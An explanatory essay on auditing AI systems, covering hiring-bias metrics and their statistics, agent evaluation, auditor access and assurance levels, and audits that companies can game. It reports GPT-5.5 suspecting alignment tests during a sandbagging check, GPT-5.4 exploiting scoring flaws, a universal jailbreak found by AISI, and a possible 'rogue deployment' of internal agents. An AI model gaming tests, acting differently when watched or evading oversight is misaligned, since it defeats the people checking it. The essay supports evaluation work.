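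Many tools give a score instead of a yes or no. For these, New York chose to compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. *Local Law 144* (2023), an analysis of the city's proposed metrics, found that they underestimate bias in a range of theoretical examples. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and 50 from each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, meaning the two groups' shares are equal. But if the ten highest scorers are all from group A and the employer interviews only those ten, nobody from group B gets an interview.

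Equal selection rates can also hide a difference in how well a tool recognises good candidates. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and the tool selects 30 from each. All 30 from group A are qualified, but only 15 of the 30 from group B are, so a qualified applicant from group B is half as likely to be selected as one from group A. The impact ratio is again 1.0. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) lists another measure, the equal opportunity difference, which compares the share of qualified people that the tool selects in each group. Here it is 15/50 − 30/50, or minus 30 percentage points.

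*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) gives a practical reason for a law to use the impact ratio: an auditor can calculate it without knowing who was qualified. Employers rarely know whether the people they turned down were qualified.

### Small samples, missing records and pooled data

Group B had only 40 applicants, so chance could easily have produced the ratio of 0.75. A 95% uncertainty interval gives the range of underlying ratios that are reasonably compatible with the data. A standard approximation works with the logarithm of the ratio:

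ln(0.75) ± 1.96 × √(1/9 − 1/40 + 1/60 − 1/200)

Converted back from logarithms, the interval runs from 0.41 to 1.38. The tool might select people from group B less than half as often as people from group A, or it might select group B more often. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval would run from 0.62 to 0.91. That would be good evidence that the tool selects group B less often, though the true ratio could still be above or below 0.8.

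A large sample can reveal a problem that the four-fifths rule misses. If a tool selects 6,000 of 20,000 people from group A and 1,000 of 4,000 from group B, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.83, which is above the rule's 0.8 threshold. But the difference is far too large to be due to chance, and the tool would have selected 200 more people from group B at group A's rate. The federal guidelines allowed agencies to disregard a large gap based on small numbers, and to act on a smaller one that was significant both statistically and in practice.

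Missing demographic records add uncertainty that the interval doesn't cover. Suppose another 40 people applied without stating their group, and the tool selected 12 of them. If those 12 all belonged to group A and the 28 rejected people to group B, the ratio would fall to 0.39. If the groups were reversed, group B's selection rate would be about one and a half times group A's. Neither extreme is likely, but people's reasons for withholding their race or sex may differ between groups, so an auditor can't assume that the missing records resemble the rest.

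In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) found that the effect of missing data is hard to judge without a baseline. Tomar simulated audits on American census data, each of which compared several methods of making a model fairer and recommended one. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. But the audits were unstable even with all the labels, since rerunning them with a different random seed changed the recommendation 53.8% of the time.

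The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the reruns also drew different samples of people. Tomar hid the labels from the models but kept them for the evaluation, so the experiment doesn't capture an auditor's uncertainty about who belongs to which group.

Auditors can get larger numbers by pooling records from several employers that use the same tool. The federal guidelines let agencies consider evidence from a longer period or from similar use elsewhere when numbers were small. But pooling can reverse a result if the employers differ:

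| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 50 of 100 (50%) | 105 of 300 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Employer Y | 30 of 300 (10%) | 7 of 100 (7%) | 0.70 |
| Both together | 80 of 400 (20%) | 112 of 400 (28%) | 1.40 |

Two employers can each select applicants from group B at a lower rate than other applicants, while their pooled records show a higher rate for group B. This can happen when most of group B applied to the employer that accepts a larger share of its applicants. An auditor who pools records should therefore publish the result for each employer, or at least check that the pooled figure doesn't hide such a pattern.

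If real records are too scarce, an auditor may have to test the tool on invented applicants. New York's rules allow this, but the published summary must explain why the auditor didn't use historical data and where the test data came from, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The rules give no guidance on how to create such data. The resulting ratio measures how the tool treats invented applicants, who may differ from real ones.

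### When an audit finds nothing

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 300 dangerous requests and it refuses every one. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If the chatbot fails with probability p on each independent request, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1%. At 95% confidence, the test therefore can't exclude a failure rate of about one in a hundred, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million such requests. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a shortcut to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication: with n patients and no complications, the upper limit is about 3/n. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the auditor of the chatbot would need about 30,000 requests without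 a failure.

Even the 1% limit depends on two assumptions. The first is that the requests are independent, and 300 rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 300. The second is that they resemble the requests the system will receive, which fails against a determined attacker, who searches for a request that works. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past its safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. Testing with ordinary dangerous requests would not have revealed this jailbreak, even if the model had refused a long run of them.

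Finding no evidence of a problem is thus different from finding evidence that there is no problem. The second requires a test that would probably have detected a problem large enough to matter. In the hiring example, if the tool's true selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, an auditor with 200 applicants from one group and 40 from the other has only about a 15% chance of getting a statistically significant result. An 80% chance would take about 540 applicants from each group, so a vendor that wants a clean report has a reason to prefer the smaller sample.

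A frontier model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when good scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its recorded reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those runs and in none of the comparison runs. OpenAI, which reports these figures, accepts that they are reason for caution. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test might behave differently when it doesn't.

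### Criteria set in advance

A company that picks the standard after seeing its results can pick one it meets. To prevent this, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor judges the system against public criteria derived beforehand from a law or another standard. Each criterion has to be specific enough for the auditor to decide from the evidence whether the system meets it. Lam and colleagues also want auditors to be trained and accredited, and at least some of the results to be published.

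In the version they describe most fully, the company runs its own tests and the auditor checks the evidence, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. Their criteria for New York's hiring law cover more than impact ratios. The company must justify its choice of data and of the outcome it counts, since interview rates and hiring rates can give different ratios. It must put someone with the power to change the product in charge of bias risks, and it must have assessed those risks. That assessment can change the measurement. For instance, if the company finds that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should ask whether the ratio reflects who appears on that page.

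The main objection is that a system can meet a criterion while the harm persists. One example is the tool that had a perfect impact ratio but treated qualified people unequally. Tomar found another in a method that sets a different cut-off score for each group to equalise error rates. The method narrowed the gap between groups defined by both race and sex by 8.7 percentage points, but overall accuracy fell by 13.3 points, and so did accuracy for the worst-served group. (On a measure better suited to the method, the losses were 5.7 and 3.2 points.) An audit that measured only the gap would have recorded an improvement, although the model became less accurate for nearly everyone.

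Lam and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that overly restrictive legal requirements can reduce an audit to a checklist, and note that a hiring tool doesn't have to pass its audit to comply with New York's law. They disclose that they all worked for BABL AI, a company that sells these audits.

Setting criteria in advance is still worth doing because it stops a company from moving the threshold afterwards, and publishing the criteria lets critics challenge bad ones. But a pass shows only that a system met the criteria someone thought to write down. Buolamwini noticed that some software could not detect her face at all, which a criterion about gender errors among detected faces would not have revealed. Auditors also need some time to look for problems the criteria don't cover.

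### Agents and the effort spent on them

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its results depend on both the model and the harness (also called a scaffold), which is the surrounding software that supplies the tools, stores notes and retries failed steps. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do by adjusting the harness, the instructions and the amount of computing time.

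A model's score can depend heavily on the set-up used to test it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a study independent of the developers, cites a 2025 forecast that compared low- and high-effort set-ups for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, the model scored 33% with the low-effort set-up and 62.2% with the high-effort one. An auditor who reported only the lower figure would have understated the model's ability on these tasks by almost half.

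In guidance published in May 2026, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier steps and kept the relevant information. OpenAI also cites AISI's own hacking exercises, where performance improved by up to 59% when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI concludes that in such cases an auditor should report the result as a lower bound on the model's ability.

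The right set-up depends on the claim. To find out what a model can do at its best, the auditor should use the strongest harness and budget that a capable user could plausibly have. To compare models, the auditor should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and choose the harness or set of harnesses beforehand, even if this understates what some models can do. To test safeguards, the auditor should attack them with the skill and resources that a real attacker would have. OpenAI adds that too large a budget can exaggerate the danger.

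OpenAI has an interest in these rules, which ask auditors to run its models at least once in Codex, its own coding agent. A developer can dismiss almost any disappointing score as poor elicitation. But independent evidence also shows that the set-up matters, though it is hard to say why. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), researchers had a Codex agent stop and report its difficulties before continuing. On one set of puzzle games, the set-ups with higher average scores also had higher average costs. The better set-ups may have helped the agent to think, or may just have made it think for longer. Success can also raise the cost, because an agent that reaches more levels keeps playing.

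A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that an ability is harmless. If attempts are independent and an attacker can tell when one has worked, then

expected cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate.

An agent that succeeds 2% of the time at $5 an attempt costs an average of $250 per success. A criminal gang could easily afford that, so a reader who saw only the success rate would probably underestimate the threat.

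More effort can raise or lower a model's safety result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that scaffolds made some models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user at the expense of the truth, and made others less so. An auditor therefore can't correct the bare model's result with a standard adjustment, and has to test the model in the scaffold that people will use.

Someone also has to check that a model's successes are real. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A score can also understate a model's ability if a task is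 impossible to solve or the model refuses to attempt it.

### What readers need beside the number

| Published number | What readers need with it |
|---|---|
| Error rate | Number of cases tested; number that got no answer; confidence threshold, and the one customers use |
| Impact ratio | People selected and total applicants in each group; outcome counted; uncertainty interval; number of people whose group is unknown; results for each employer |
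| No failures found | Number of independent trials; how the auditor chose them; smallest failure rate or gap that the test would probably have detected |
| Pass or fail | The criterion, who set it and when; known harms that it doesn't cover |
| Agent's score | Exact model and settings; tools, harness and safeguards; budget and number of attempts; cost per success; whether the score was still rising; successes that reviewers rejected |

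Most of this takes little effort to provide, since the auditor already has it. Under Tomar's proposed standard for fairness audits, auditors would also report the result from a rerun with a different random seed, so readers can see how much it varies by chance. Tomar has not yet tested the standard with the regulators and buyers it is meant to help. Agent tests are harder to disclose in full, because a detailed account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. OpenAI therefore makes its list subject to security and confidentiality.

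If there is room for only one addition, it should be the raw counts. From "9 of 40, against 60 of 200", a reader can work out the ratio (0.75) as well as its uncertainty and the effect of one more selection, neither of which can be worked out from the ratio alone.

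## Access and how much assurance it supports

How far a reader can rely on a test result depends on what else the auditor could see. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 300 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. From the answers alone, the auditor can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter stopped the requests before they reached it, but could find out if allowed to switch the filter off. With the company's logs, the auditor could also check whether real attackers send requests like these, and interviews might reveal that the staff already know of an attack that works.

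In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading language models could do little more than send inputs and read outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors should also have white-box access to the model and "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the company built, tested and deployed it. Industry had argued against deeper access. While lobbying on the European Union's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than reading its source code, such as input/output auditing.

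Casper and colleagues based their argument on a survey of what each technique can do. Much of their evidence came from image classifiers and openly available models, and they did not compare complete audits of the same system at different levels of access.

### What each kind of access can settle

An auditor can prove that a fault exists using only a system's inputs and outputs, as *Gender Shades* did. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every audit should include at least this level of access, because the answers come from the system itself and the same test works whatever is inside it. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful, but object that favourable results cover only the requests the auditor thought of and others like them. The auditor has to rely on what the company says about everything else, including what the training data contained.

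Some developers also show the auditor the probability that the model gives to each possible next word fragment, usually as a logarithm. These log-probabilities make rare behaviour easier to measure. Suppose a model must answer a dangerous question with "yes" or "no" and picks "yes" 0.2% of the time. By the 3/n shortcut for rare events, an auditor who only reads answers would need about 3 / 0.002 = 1,500 tries for a 95% chance of seeing a "yes" at least once. With log-probabilities, the auditor can read the 0.2% from a single reply. The method helps less with long answers, since a model could phrase the same instructions in many ways, and with models that reason before they answer, because the probability depends on the reasoning.

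Raw reasoning text can show why a model failed at a task when the answer alone may not, since a model that lacks an ability and one that is hiding it may give the same wrong answer. The signs that GPT-5.5 suspected an alignment test were also in its recorded reasoning. But Casper and colleagues note that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models made those decisions. Reasoning text may have the same weakness, so finding no plan to cheat in it is only weak evidence that the model had none.

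Auditors can test a model without its safeguards to see what could happen if they failed. The developer can let the auditor switch off the filters, or supply a "helpful-only" model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received both the final model and a version without safeguards. OpenAI also supplied raw reasoning text, a guide to setting up its coding harness and answers to a questionnaire about key claims. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account. An auditor can compare versions with and without safeguards to estimate how much of the protection comes from the safeguards. But the auditor can't confirm through queries alone that the two are otherwise the same model, or that the company has no stronger one in house.

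An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output, and use this to search for harmful inputs instead of guessing. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using open models whose weights they had, and then tried them on the closed ones. Fine-tuning, or training a model a little further, tests whether a dangerous ability is missing or only hidden. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training, so a refusal doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. This matters most for models that customers can fine-tune or thieves could steal.

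Internal access may also support a favourable claim about a system, for which queries alone give weak evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to a user's politics. An auditor could train a classifier to detect from the model's internal state whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier found no trace of this, that would be better evidence against pandering than many even-handed replies. But a capable chatbot probably does represent the user's politics, and the auditor would then have to work out whether this affects its answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for doing this are imperfect, and that some black-box attacks on language models, including handwritten ones, compete well with white-box attacks.

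None of these tests shows how the company behaves. An auditor needs documents, logs and interviews to learn whether staff followed the release procedure or who can copy the weights. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust. Tests of public chatbots could not have supported this conclusion, because it depends on the companies' internal monitoring.

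Documents also let an auditor check a company's reasoning. METR (2026) used unpublished material to review Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Such a review can expose a gap or a contradiction, but the company usually chooses the documents. Raw logs are harder to slant than summaries, and interviews with several people may reveal that staff don't follow a written procedure, but auditors still can't ask about models they don't know exist.

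### Two proposals from 2026

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to make it concrete.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Suggested use |
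|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries; raw reasoning text; versions without safety training; filters that the evaluator can switch off | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions); outline of the training topics; how the filters work; statements about internal tests | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds log-probabilities, fine-tuning, control of sampling and the filters' responses | Adds tool settings and detailed test methods | Significant jumps in capability |
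| AL3 | Adds full access to internal activations and gradients, and direct access to the filters | Adds the contents of datasets and full internal test reports | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

Evaluators get at least 20 business days for testing at the first two levels, and more at the third. Charnock and colleagues judged that companies could already offer AL2. They found no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the argument for AL3 rests on work with open models. They relied on public reports and acknowledged that companies may give evaluators access that those reports don't mention.

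Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) assessed the security risks of access for RUSI, a British defence think tank, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, they adopted the same three levels and rated how much each type of access would help a thief or saboteur. They rated the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous. Queries and test results had the lowest overall risk, but they rated even queries "high" for helping people get round safeguards. The ratings are expert opinion, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google, which has an interest in how much auditors see, supported the project.

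### Theft, secrets and privacy

Companies have good reasons to limit auditors' access. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without the company's filters or monitoring. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, weights included, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. More limited access can also reveal confidential information. Researchers have recovered details of a closed model's architecture from its log-probabilities, and an auditor who works for several companies might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Logs can contain medical questions or business plans that users never agreed to show an outsider. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law restricts access to some datasets and that export controls may keep foreign auditors from seeing certain information.

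The risk from auditors is hard to estimate. Hurel and colleagues describe incidents including a former Google employee accused of stealing trade secrets and the theft of login tokens from a chatbot supplier, but no case of a contracted auditor stealing a model. They warn that some of the threats are hypothetical. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. This evidence better supports taking precautions than refusing auditors access.

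To protect confidential information, developers can have auditors work on company computers in a secure room at the developer's offices and take nothing away, much as nuclear inspectors work on site. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it would instead let evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

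OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but complained that the terms gave them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

Auditors can also work remotely, through an interface that runs white-box methods while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In one design, the auditor develops a test on a mock model with mock data, then submits it to run on the real model and data. The interface can't return everything the auditor asks for, because some internal values could be used to reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

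Staged access limits the damage from any one leak. An auditor might begin with query access and get further access only when a test requires it, through accounts that expire automatically. A company can also divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything, though each may then miss a fault that involves more than one part.

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, since a developer that sees them can train a model on them. A secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read, protects both sides. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the questions, and only the agreed results come out. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried this with software from OpenMined, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials used only small systems that were not in production. Another technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets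 a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. Charnock and colleagues expect such tools will need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale. An auditor who receives only the agreed results is also less likely to notice something odd that nobody thought to ask about.

### How long the auditor gets

The European code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, so those evaluations were too short to meet even AL1. In a week, an auditor can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. But if a fault in the harness lowers an agent's score, the auditor may not have time to find the fault, fix it and repeat the run. The published score would then understate the model's capability.

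Longer tests also have drawbacks. The developer's staff have to supervise them, the release may be delayed, and the developer may keep changing the model until the tested version is quite different from the one it ships. Some kinds of access save time, such as log-probabilities, which give a precise estimate from fewer samples. But a large set of documents is of little use if it arrives two days before the deadline. Charnock and colleagues assume that the size of the evaluation team stays the same, but a company could offer 20 days to a team too small to use them. Readers should therefore know how many people did the testing as well as how long it took.

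### Auditing without permission

An uninvited auditor has none of these arrangements and has to accept the same terms of service as other customers. Those terms may forbid fake accounts, automated queries or attempts to get round safeguards, all of which are ordinary audit methods. A company that objects can close the account or sue. In the United States, the auditor also has to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access.

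Auditors face less risk of prosecution than they did when Sandvig and colleagues raised the concern in 2014. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a system do not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using it for an improper purpose. The court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. That policy is about security flaws, so it may not cover a test for bias, and it doesn't stop a company from suing an auditor or closing their account.

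In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", in which AI developers would promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research or suspend the accounts of those who do it. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to offer protection as well, but only to auditors who follow established good practice, and without leaving a gap in liability. A journalist or student might struggle to show that they follow such practice. Hurel and colleagues would put safe-harbour terms in the contract between developer and evaluator, so an auditor without a contract would not be covered. The contract would also require the evaluator to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours.

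Models whose weights anyone can download are the main exception. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations that METR carried out on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. An uninvited auditor of such a model has the weights but not the company's records.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is the degree of confidence that an audit justifies in its conclusion. It depends on the evidence, not on whether the conclusion is favorable, so an auditor could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. Auditors in other industries distinguish between limited and reasonable assurance, neither of which is a guarantee. For limited assurance, the auditor typically writes that they found nothing to suggest that a statement is wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does much more checking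 and then writes that the statement is right in all material respects.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues adapted the idea to frontier AI companies with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These are separate from the three access levels above.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
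| Main access | Queries to several versions; reasoning text; output scores; a few internal documents | Some model internals; samples of logs; safety records; staff from several departments | All models in full; any record, process or relevant employee | As AAL-3, plus hardware, buildings and tamper-evident logs |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
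| Can't detect | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; secret systems; sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware suppliers | Completely new methods of evasion |
| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests and interview a few key staff, but mostly accept what the company tells them. They might conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, attack the safeguards at length and compare written policy with what staff describe. They could report that they reproduced the company's capability results and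 that the company followed its release procedure for this model.

AAL-3 auditors would watch training runs and major decisions as they happen. They would use compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its computing power, to conclude that it had done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. At AAL-4, several independent teams would make unannounced inspections and test samples of hardware for tampering. Brundage and colleagues base this level on arms-control treaty verification. In their example, the auditors confirm that a company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat.

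They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

### How far readers can rely on the levels

The scheme's main merit is that it ties each conclusion to a list of what the audit could have missed, which would make it harder for a company to present three weeks of testing as a verdict on its whole operation. But the levels mostly describe what goes into an audit, so for now AAL-2 is better evidence of effort than of accuracy. Two teams with the same access and time may differ greatly in skill, and Brundage and colleagues give no evidence that they would find the same faults. Researchers could test this by planting faults in a model and in a set of company records, giving several teams identical access, and counting how many faults each team finds.

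Real audits also don't fit neatly into one level. METR's pilot used internal information from four companies, which resembles AAL-2, but its assessment window was one month. The METR team in Anthropic's offices may see more than AAL-2 requires, but it is unclear whether the team can examine anything it likes, as an AAL-3 auditor could.

The labels also conflict. Charnock and colleagues place raw reasoning text in AL1, but Hurel and colleagues, who took their levels from the same proposal, place it in AL2. Brundage and colleagues include raw output scores in AAL-1, but these come with full access only at AL3. An auditor should therefore list exactly what the company provided and use the level only as a summary.

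Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Both dates look optimistic. An AAL-3 audit needs full access to every model, reliable compute accounting and payment from someone other than the audited company. The closest arrangements, at Anthropic and OpenAI, began only in October and November 2026. AAL-4 also depends on hardware checks that still need research.

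Audits at the two highest levels are also better at ruling out lies than at predicting what a model will do. With complete records, an auditor could establish which models a company had trained and how it had tested them. Even if the company was honest, the auditor still couldn't be sure how a model would act in untested situations, and access to the weights wouldn't resolve this while methods for interpreting them remain immature. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain at AAL-3.

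Another objection concerns the role of the lead auditor, who under the scheme may hire specialists but is responsible for everything from the tests to the overall conclusion. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued on the forum LessWrong that producing facts and judging risk need different skills. People who test a company's defences by breaking into its network don't have to work for the organisation that judges the risk from the company's models. Buck also expects most of the relevant facts to come from the company anyway.

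Brundage and colleagues want one lead auditor so that no risk is missed between two specialists. Separate organisations could avoid that problem if the one that judges the risk could order more tests. Otherwise, a company could leave out an awkward test and the assessor could do little more than point out the gap. Separation would also help when the evidence is secret, because a second group of assessors with access to the same evidence could check conclusions that readers can't.

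Assessors also disagree about how to count information that a company withholds. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. Buck acknowledges that companies could otherwise benefit from hiding problems, but warns that ratings lowered for nondisclosure are easy to discredit. For example, the rating project AI Lab Watch initially gave Google a poor security score because the company had disclosed little, which made the ratings less credible to some people at Google DeepMind. An auditor can avoid much of this dispute by reporting what the evidence shows separately from what the auditor requested but didn't receive.

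## Whether the tested system is the one in use

An auditor can measure a system correctly and still mislead readers about the product people use. The company may improve only what the auditor tests, as Microsoft and Amazon perhaps did with gender classification. The system may behave differently for the auditor than for everyone else, either because the company arranges this or because the model detects that it is being tested. Or the company may change the system after the audit.

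### What the tested answers leave open

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, worked out what an auditor could guarantee if a company gamed an AI audit. Their auditor sends questions to a model and sees only its yes-or-no answers. The company has to keep giving the same answers to those questions, because the auditor could ask them again, but it can change its answers to any question the auditor didn't ask.

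Suppose the auditor wants to know the gap between two groups' approval rates. Call the gap μ(h) for a model h, and the auditor's estimate m. Many different models could have given the answers the auditor saw. The audit is manipulation-proof to within a margin ε if

|μ(h) − m| ≤ ε for every model h that fits those answers.

The findings of this audit have to be correct for any model the company could swap in without contradicting itself, not just for the model tested, as in an ordinary audit.

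For example, suppose a bank has 1,000 customers in group A and 1,000 in group B. The auditor picks 100 at random from each group, and the model approves 30 of each 100, so the estimated gap in approval rates is zero. If the model works like a lookup table that stores those 200 answers, it can give any answer for the other 1,800 customers. It could approve every untested customer in group A and none in group B, making the approval rates 93% (930/1,000) and 3% (30/1,000), a gap of 90 percentage points. It could also do the reverse, so the auditor's evidence is consistent with any gap from −90 to +90 points.

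Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved the general rule for models that can fit any set of answers:

spread of possible gaps = 2 − (share of group A tested + share of group B tested).

If the auditor tests 10% of each group, the spread is 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8, or 180 points. The spread depends only on how many people are tested in each group, so choosing the questions carefully does no better than picking people at random. To narrow the spread to 10 points, the auditor would have to test 95% of each group.

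An inflexible model is much easier to audit. Suppose the auditor knows that the bank approves everyone above a single credit-score cut-off, and that there are 1,000 possible scores. The auditor can find the cut-off with ten questions by repeatedly halving the range, since 2^10 = 1,024. An auditor who has the customers' scores then knows the bank's decision for every customer.

Most real models lie between these extremes. Godinot and colleagues tried four kinds of model on three datasets and audited 10% of the people in each. On income data for 22,268 people, linear models left little room for manipulation, but the most flexible tree-based models left a spread close to the maximum of 2. On a dataset of only 395 students, even simple models could fit enough of the data to be hard to audit. They conclude that regulators need more than black-box access.

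These are worst cases. A bank that approved everyone in one group would lose money on bad loans, and it would have to know which questions came from the auditor to keep those answers unchanged. A random sample still gives a good estimate if the company is honest, but it gives very little protection against a company that sees the questions and then cheats.

*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) applies the same idea to large language models. The auditor tracks a family of smaller stand-in models that match the answers so far, and the range of possible fairness values narrows as more answers arrive. But the range covers only the stand-ins, so it is reliable only if one of them imitates the real model well.

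### Notice, surprise and secret questions

Yan and Zhang assume that a question gets the same answer whoever asks it. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. They give the example of a social media platform that uses a more lenient moderation model during an audit and switches back afterwards. To detect this kind of manipulation, the auditor collects examples with known correct answers, such as posts that any reasonable filter should allow. A platform that falsifies its answers to look fair tends to get more of these wrong. The examples have to stay private, because a platform that knows exactly what the auditor expects can choose answers that look both fair and honest.

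In the real cases that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite, scientists found inconsistencies in data that Meta had given them, and critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study. Neither discrepancy proves an attempt to deceive. Routine updates could also make a system behave differently during a study. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists changes to the Facebook feed algorithm on four days in October 2020 alone.

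According to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, regulators usually have to warn a platform before auditing it, which gives the platform time to prepare. But auditors who give no notice usually see no more than a customer does, and METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to get deeper access to GPT-5.6 Sol.

An auditor can get much of the benefit of both cooperative and covert testing. The company can know that an audit is under way without knowing the dates, accounts or questions. After the cooperative tests, the auditor can repeat some of them through ordinary customer accounts, a few at a time and mixed with everyday requests. A difference in results too large to be chance would need an explanation. The contract for a commissioned audit can permit this repeat testing, so the auditor doesn't have to break the terms of service.

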